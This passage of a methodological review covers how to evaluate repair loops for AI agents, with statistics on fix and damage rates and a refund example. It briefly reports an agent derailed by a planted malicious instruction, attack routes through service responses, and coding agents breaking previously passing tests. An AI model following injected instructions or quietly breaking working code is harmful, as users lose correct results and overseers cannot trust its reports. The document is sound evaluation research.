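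*EvoUndo* measures whether an edit is reversible, not whether it harms other tasks, so it gives no damage rate. Its undo also reverts only the harness. For example, removing a bad refund instruction doesn't recover the money the agent paid out while the instruction was in force.

### Actions that a rerun can't undo

A rerun can't take back the €60 payment, but the agent may be able to reverse it another way. El Hamraoui and colleagues call a write operation irreversible if, at the time of recovery, the agent has no operation that can restore the state from just before the write using only the information available then.

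By this definition, whether an action is irreversible depends on the agent's tools and records. The payment is irreversible if only the bank's staff can cancel the transfer. Deleting a customer's address is reversible if the agent kept a copy. Paying the missing €60 gives the customer the right amount, but it doesn't make the first payment reversible, because the account never returns to its earlier state.

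Drift begins only when the run no longer matches any valid trace, so in the refund example it need not begin with the search at step 2. An agent could open the outdated page, notice its date, find the current policy and still pay the correct €120. If the valid traces include such a run, drift begins with the €60 payment, and a system that waits for drift before acting is too late to prevent that payment.

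The recovery method has a small model walk backwards through the trace from a suspected onset, which another system has to supply. The model judges each step until it has found several good ones in a row. What happens next depends on the drifted part of the run:

- If the agent only read information and the cause has passed, the system resets the conversation to before the drift.
- If the cause is still there, like the outdated page in the document store, the system also adds a warning.
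- If the agent changed anything, the system hands the case to a person.

El Hamraoui and colleagues tested the two kinds of drift without writes on 40 AppWorld tasks. They derailed GPT-4o by planting a malicious instruction. The table gives the percentage of goals completed, with either a trained model of 2 billion parameters or GPT-4o itself in charge of the recovery:

| Cause of the drift | No drift | Drift, no recovery | Recovery by small model | Recovery by GPT-4o |
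|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has passed | 35.3 | 0 | 27.5 | 32.5 |
| Still present | 42.5 | 0 | 35.0 | 45.0 |

Recovery clearly helped, but there were too few tasks for smaller differences to mean much. Even without drift, the same agent scored 35.3% in one experiment and 42.5% in the other. The experiments included no payments or other writes. Every recovery run contained planted drift, so the results don't show how often the method would roll back a correct run, and the paper reports no damage rate.

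### Consistent notes and a wrong answer

An agent can also lose track of what it has already agreed to. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) distinguishes two forms of this. Suppose the agent has noted that the order arrived 20 days ago and that the shop refunds the full price within 30 days. If it then adds the old rule about half refunds, its notes contradict each other. If it leaves the notes unchanged but still offers €60, the notes are consistent but the answer violates them. Kawada calls the second case "satisfiable drift", whether or not a repair caused the wrong answer.

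The benchmark, DRIFT-BENCH, contains 816 test problems, such as schedules and seating plans, in which a user adds new conditions over 4 to 10 turns. The system keeps a list of the conditions. After each turn, a program checks whether they can all be met at once and whether the answer satisfies them. When either check fails, the model gets up to two more tries. It receives the name of the failed check and, if the list contradicts itself, the conditions that clash.

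This feedback raised accuracy by 1.8 to 15.0 points over the best method without it, in four open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters. In 98% to 100% of the remaining errors, the list was consistent but the answer violated it. A repair loop that checks only for contradictions in the agent's notes would miss nearly all of these errors.

The share depends partly on the benchmark. Its generator accepts only conditions that can all hold together, so a contradiction can arise only when the system records something wrongly. Contradictions would probably be more common with real customers, who change their minds. The accuracies are net figures, so they don't show how many correct answers the extra tries made wrong.

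### How often do coding agents break tests that passed before?

Programmers catch regression bugs by rerunning regression tests after a change. Benchmarks built from real software therefore use both fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the faulty code and must pass after the fix, and pass-to-pass tests, which pass before the fix and must still pass after it. For the faulty refund function, the test at 20 days is fail-to-pass, while those at 5 and 40 days are pass-to-pass. A patch that always returns the full price would pass the test at 20 days but fail the one at 40.

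*TDAD* (2026) defines two breakage rates using pass-to-pass tests, which passed before a patch and should still pass after it. The test-level rate is the share of all these tests that fail after the agents' patches, and the instance-level rate is the share of patches that break at least one. On 100 tasks, a coding agent's patches broke 562 tests, or 6.08%. When the agent also received a map of which tests depended on which code, its patches broke 155, or 1.82%. When it was told to work in a test-driven way but did not receive the map, its patches broke 799.

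The reduction is less certain than it looks, because a few bad patches could account for most of it. *TDAD* mentions a single patch that broke 322 tests. With the map, the agent also submitted no patch for 26% of the tasks, and these tasks don't count towards the breakage rates.

Stronger agents also break existing behaviour. In *TensorBench* (2026), agents extended a large numerical computing library. Among their failed attempts, the share that broke at least one existing test ranged from 44.1% for Codex 5.3 to 65.4% for Gemini 3.1. Because these percentages cover only failed attempts, they aren't overall damage rates. Codex 5.5 had 19 failures in which every test it had written passed and only an existing test broke. A repair loop that relied on the agent's own new tests would not have started in these cases.

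Agents could run the existing tests themselves, but they often pick the wrong ones. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) found that agents with a fixed workflow ran regression tests on most tasks. Agents that chose their own steps did so less often, and agents in general struggled to find the relevant tests. Running the right test file doesn't guarantee a correct patch either. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), 28% of the patches failed the benchmark's hidden tests even though the agent had run the module or file that contained them and its own test run had passed.

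The best recent evidence on later tasks comes from Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They turned the histories of 140 software projects into 280 chains of 20 requests. An agent works through a chain in order, each time in a new conversation and on the code it left behind. Hidden tests check the new request and all earlier ones, but the agent never learns the results. A chain is complete if all the tests pass at the end. The table shows six of the ten agents, with eight attempts per chain:

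| Model | Chains completed | Attempts in which a passing test broke |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 22.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 35.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 40.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 30.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 42.4% |

The last column counts a break even if the agent repaired it later. Most of these breaks come from ordinary work on new requests, so the column doesn't measure how often a repair loop causes damage. It does show how easily a capable agent disturbs its own earlier work over 20 changes.

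Mistakes also affect later tasks. A request failed about twice as often when the code it built on was broken, and agents eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the failing tests. They couldn't reliably find mistakes by reading the code either, and were right 53% of the time when judging whether an implementation was correct.

Cuadron and Gupta then added a minimal repair loop. After each failed request, the agent was told only that verification had failed and got one chance to repair its work. This raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. A mistake no longer hurt later requests once the agent had repaired it. But the share of chains in which a passing test broke at some point rose by 3 to 9 points.

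The loop did this damage even though an oracle triggered it. The hidden tests sent the agent back only to requests it had just failed, so false alarms did not cause the damage. An oracle protects right answers only when the tasks are separate. Here, all 20 requests share the same code, so a repair for request 12 can break what the agent built for request 5.

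## How should a repair method be tested so that fixes and drift both show?

A test that contains only failures can't reveal damage to correct behaviour. *AgentTether* (2026), for example, evaluates a repair method only on retail, airline and banking tasks that the agent had already failed, so its success rates can't show whether the method would have broken a correct run. The damage from Cuadron and Gupta's loop was visible only because hidden tests kept checking requests that already worked.

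### One set of first runs, several arms

A shop could test its refund loop as follows:

1. Choose tasks in the same mix that the agent meets in use. Write down in advance which comparisons matter and how much damage is acceptable.
2. Run the agent once on each task and save the trace and, where possible, the state before each step.
3. Give every run to the loop without revealing which ones failed, and let it use its own trigger and checks.
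4. Start each control arm from the same first runs.
5. Grade all results with a verifier that the loop can't access.

Separate grading matters because a loop's own checks can be much too lenient. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (Rykhtik, 2026) reports a small experiment of this kind on 72 programming tasks. One of the two models got 37 first answers right, but the loop's checks accepted 54. If those checks had also graded the experiment, the model's measured accuracy would have been 75% instead of 51%. The loop never reworked the 17 wrong answers it had accepted, so even a perfect repairer could have reached only 55 of 72.

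Each control arm removes a different rival explanation for the loop's success:

| Arm | What happens when the trigger fires | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | The first result stands | The agent was already this good |
| Fresh run | The agent starts over, with the same token budget and acceptance rule as the loop | Any second attempt would have helped |
| Placebo replay | The agent repeats its original action at the chosen step and continues | The rest of the run went better by luck |
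| Change elsewhere | A change of the same size goes in at a random step | Any small change would have helped, wherever it was |

A repair message may help merely by making the agent more careful. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) controls for this with a message that matches the real one in length, structure and forcefulness but lacks the information under test. Its untreated arm sends no message but records when the trigger would have fired, so trigger rates can be compared across all arms.

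It may also help to add an arm that applies a standard patch without any diagnosis. In *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark of data-processing tasks with planted faults, simple patches such as filling in missing values or deleting duplicates restored the correct output for 50.9% of the visible faults but located the fault in only 5.7% of cases. For refunds, such a patch might be "always pay the full price", which fixes the €60 ticket but also pays customers who send something back after the deadline.

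The mix of tasks matters because of the break-even rule. *MASIF* replayed 50 successful runs for each agent system as well as the failed ones. For MetaGPT on general knowledge questions, the correction raised the share of rescued failures by 46.2 points over the placebo but lowered the share of preserved successes from 98.0% to 91.7%. With equal numbers of failures and successes, this is a net gain of about 20 points. If the agent were right 90% of the time, the same rates would give a net loss of about 1 point. The drop in preserved successes is about three runs out of 50, so it may be due to chance, but testing only failed runs would not have shown it.

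### A worked example with 500 tasks

Suppose the shop tests its loop on 500 tickets, of which the agent got 350 right and 150 wrong:

| | No repair | Fresh run | Repair loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong results fixed, out of 150 | 0 | 24 (16%) | 45 (30%) |
| Right results broken, out of 350 | 0 | 10 (2.9%) | 14 (4.0%) |
| Right at the end, out of 500 | 350 | 364 | 381 |

The loop's raw gain is 31 tickets, or 6.2 points. A fresh run, used as the control, gains 14 tickets, so the loop gains 17 more than the control, or 3.4 points. The loop fixes 21 more tickets than the control but also breaks 4 more.

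To judge whether chance could explain the 17-ticket difference, the shop should compare the two arms ticket by ticket, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for comparing models. As in İşcan's experiment, only tickets on which the arms end differently help show which is better. Suppose that 12 tickets are fixed in both arms and 4 are broken in both. The loop is then right and the fresh run wrong on 39 tickets, and the reverse is true on 22. If the arms were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, according to McNemar's test.

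That 4% can't be calculated from the totals in the table, because it depends on how many fixes and breakages the arms have in common. If they had none in common, the split would be 55 to 38, which chance produces about 10% of the time. With the largest possible overlap, it would be 21 to 4, which chance produces about 0.1% of the time. Readers therefore can't check a paper's significance test if the paper publishes only totals.

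The shop should also test fixes and breakages separately. With the assumed overlap, the loop alone fixed 33 tickets and the fresh run alone fixed 12. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 0.3% of the time. The loop alone broke 10 and the fresh run alone broke 6, and chance would produce a split like this 45% of the time. The loop may still do extra damage, since the 95% interval for its additional damage rate runs from −1.1 to +3.4 points.

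To claim there is no important drift, the shop has to choose a limit beforehand and show that the whole interval lies below it. If the limit is 2 points, this experiment is too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests of this kind and a null test that compares two samples from the same model. For a repair loop, the null test could compare two sets of placebo replays. A clear difference between them would mean something is wrong with the experiment.

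### Many comparisons and repeated runs

The more comparisons a study makes, the more likely one is to look good by chance. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. In Rykhtik's experiment, a fresh answer fixed six tasks and broke none for one model, which has a p-value of 3.1%. Correcting for four planned comparisons raised it to 12.5%, so the result was no longer significant. *evalci* (2026), a software library for evaluations, applies such corrections to every comparison, including those a researcher might otherwise leave out of the report.

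Writing down predictions in advance also makes selective reporting harder. Of the 120 predictions that Cao and colleagues registered for their study of runtime checks, 36 failed and 14 were undetermined. They had to change their plan for AppWorld because their two registered definitions of failure produced too few failures. They chose a third after seeing those results, then registered it for a replication with 16 new programs.

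One run per arm is rarely enough. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. They calculate that, at the typical level of noise, detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% probability takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. By the same formula, detecting the shop's 3.4 points would take three or four runs per arm.

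Repeated runs don't create new tasks, though. Five runs on each of 500 tickets are not 2,500 independent results, because an unusual ticket affects all five of its runs. The shop can account for this by resampling tickets:

1. Draw 500 tickets at random from the original 500, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all runs and all arms of each ticket together, and calculate the difference between the arms.
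3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

If many tickets come from the same customer or template, the shop should draw whole groups instead of single tickets. The method is less reliable when few results change. In one of Rykhtik's comparisons, five tasks improved and none got worse. The resampled interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9 points, which excludes zero, but McNemar's test gave a p-value of 6.25%.

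More runs make the estimate for these 500 tickets more precise, but they can't show how well the tickets represent next month's. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The estimate for the wider population has a larger margin of error because it also depends on which questions happened to be in the set.

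### When nothing breaks

Suppose that a more careful loop broke none of the 350 right tickets. Its true damage rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is b, the chance of seeing no breakage in n independent successes is (1 − b)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives for side effects in small medical trials:

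upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 350, this is 0.85%, and the shortcut 3/n gives 0.86%. At that rate, repair could still break about 85 of a shop's 10,000 correct refunds a month. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 successes without a breakage. In Rykhtik's experiment, the checks wrongly rejected none of the first model's 37 correct answers, but that result is also compatible with a false alarm rate of nearly 8%.

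*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, adds that a count of zero means little unless we know how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. A verifier that checks only the amount of a refund will never find an email to the wrong customer. The loop may also have left all 350 successes alone because its trigger never fired on them. In that case, the test measures the trigger but not what a repair would do to a correct run. Forcing a repair on a sample of successes, as Cao and colleagues did with their sham calls, measures that effect directly.

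### Six numbers instead of one

The shop could report the following measures separately instead of combining them into a single score. The first two rows come from the example, and the other values are invented to show the format, with 4 million extra tokens in each arm:

| Measure | Repair loop | Fresh run |
|---|---|---|
| Fix rate | 30% | 16% |
| Damage rate | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Size of change | 15% of the words in one step | Whole run |
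| Change in later steps | 0.22 | About 0 |
| Duplicate payments | 3 | 5 |
| Extra tokens per net success | 129,000 | 286,000 |

The change in later steps needs several runs with and without the repair, since routes vary anyway. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, compare two groups of runs with a measure that, in simplified form, is

change = similarity within group 1 + similarity within group 2 − 2 × similarity between the groups

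Each term is an average over pairs of runs. If the average similarity is 0.87 among placebo replays, 0.85 among repaired runs, and 0.75 between the two groups, the change is 0.87 + 0.85 − 2 × 0.75 = 0.22. The result would be close to zero if the repair had no effect on the route, so the fresh run scores about zero even though it may replace every step.

Raj and colleagues calculate the measure twice, once for which actions the agent takes and once for their order. Adding a request for a photograph changes the first result, while swapping two lookups changes only the second. They developed the method for reworded prompts and altered environments, so applying it to repairs would be new.

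Which of two methods takes less extra time per net success can depend on the model. In Rykhtik's experiment, a fresh answer took 8 extra seconds per net success with the first model, and a repair took 56. With the second model, a fresh answer took 36 and a repair took 28. These ratios are unstable because each is based on a net gain of one to six tasks.

### Choosing between two methods

Suppose a more cautious loop fixes 30 of the 150 wrong tickets and breaks 4 of the 350 right ones. Which loop is better depends on w, the cost of a broken success relative to the cost of an unrepaired failure. The value of a method, counted in repaired failures, is

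value = fixed − w × broken

| w | First loop (45 fixed, 14 broken) | Cautious loop (30 fixed, 4 broken) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 26 |
| 1.5 | 24 | 24 |
| 3 | 3 | 18 |
| 5 | −25 | 10 |

The first loop is better than the cautious loop only if w is below 1.5. If w is above 3.2, the first loop is worse than no repair, while the cautious loop still helps if w is below 7.5. A fresh run, with 24 fixed and 10 broken, is worse than the cautious loop at any w.

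If the loop changes a correct €120 refund to €60, the customer loses the same €60 as when the loop fails to fix a refund that was wrongly set at €60, so w is 1. w is higher if staff would have caught the original failures anyway but nobody checks tickets that looked fine, or if the loop issues a second payment that the shop can't recover.

The calculation uses raw counts, without subtracting the fixes a fresh run would have made, because a customer benefits equally from a lucky fix. The subtraction matters when judging whether the repair method caused the fixes.

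### A proposed standard for claims about causes

The experiment described so far shows whether a loop helps. A claim about why the agent failed, such as that it had read the old policy, needs stronger evidence. In November 2026, Pakhomov and Nijkamp proposed a reporting standard for such claims. Under this standard, a researcher should freeze the run at a state from which it can continue, change only the part of the history blamed for the failure, let the same agent carry on, and compare the result with a suitable control from the same state.

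They distinguish four kinds of change to the history:

- correcting an error in it;
- attributing the same text to a different source, such as a tool instead of the agent;
- replacing it with harmless text of the same length;
- inserting a controlled error.

For the refund, the researcher could freeze the run just before the payment and correct both the policy page in the trace and the reasoning based on it. If the agent then pays €120, but pays €60 with the original history, the outdated policy in that history caused the lower payment.

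The standard also requires a replay certificate, a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a reference run. A claim about the exact course of one run requires the replay to reproduce the same events, while a claim about success rates only requires restored and original runs to behave alike on average, within a margin fixed in advance. Exact replay may be impossible with models on someone else's servers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to an outside provider, none of four comparable calls returned the same text, whereas their own server reproduced all 34.

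Their first argument for the standard is an example of a plausible explanation that the data didn't support. In a large collection of attacks on agents, 84.9% of the successful ones reached the agent through a response from an online service, but 84.6% of the labelled tasks delivered their attacks that way, so the high share doesn't show that such responses are especially dangerous. After they adjusted for the type of attack and unsafe behaviour, they still couldn't tell which route was more dangerous. Their second argument is the test with random tool failures, where restored copies agreed with one another but not with the original run. Several existing methods, including CausalFlow and DoVer, already continue runs after a change, but none of those they discuss reports a measured certificate.

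The standard is reasonable for a paper that claims to have repaired the cause of a failure. A team that only wants to know whether its repair loop is worth running doesn't need it, because comparing the loop with the no-repair and fresh-run arms is enough. Meeting the standard also takes many runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp outline an experiment with 288 saved states and three runs per arm, and even that would reliably detect only differences of about 8 to 10 points or more. Nobody has run it yet, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't apply the standard in either of their own measurements.

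### Outside a simulator

Testers can't reset real services to an earlier state. In one run that Luan and colleagues recorded, Wikipedia's server answered normally, but during the replay it refused because of too many requests. Similarly, a shop can't reverse a payment just so that testers can run a control arm.

The shop could instead assign live tickets at random to the loop or to a fresh run, but each ticket would then have only one result, so the test couldn't show which tickets the loop fixed or broke. To detect the 3.4-point difference with 80% probability, the shop would also need about 2,600 tickets in each arm, compared with about 820 in total for a paired test with the same rates. If the loop acts before the payment, the shop can record both the amount the agent was about to pay and the amount the loop chose, and have a person grade both.

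A judge's mistakes can make a repair method appear to break correct results. If a judge wrongly rejects 3.3% of correct results at random, grading the same 350 correct tickets again, unchanged, produces about 12 "breakages", close to the 14 in the example. Luan and colleagues estimated a similar error rate for their judge, although it was deciding whether a rerun had reproduced the same failure.

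Adding more votes from a model may not be enough to catch bad repairs. In one experiment in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026), a majority of eight judgments accepted 24% of the repairs that had turned a correct plan into an incorrect one. People can check the results with less work by starting with the tickets whose verdict changed, which in the example is 59 out of 500 for the loop, and then checking a sample of the rest to find errors that the judge made both times.

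Successes that don't reliably repeat are harder to deal with. When *MASIF* replayed successful runs on assistant questions without changing anything, only 36.7% succeeded again. With a corrected step, 40.4% did. Without the unchanged replays as a placebo, the correction would seem to have broken about 60% of the successful runs, although it did no measurable harm. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found similar instability without any replay, with 42% of the agent set-ups it tested completing their task in some runs but not others.

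For such tasks, a single first run is not a reliable way to label a ticket right or wrong. The shop could run each ticket five times without the loop and five times with it, and measure damage as the fall in success rate. A drop from five successes to two is much stronger evidence of damage than a drop from three to two, which would often happen by chance.
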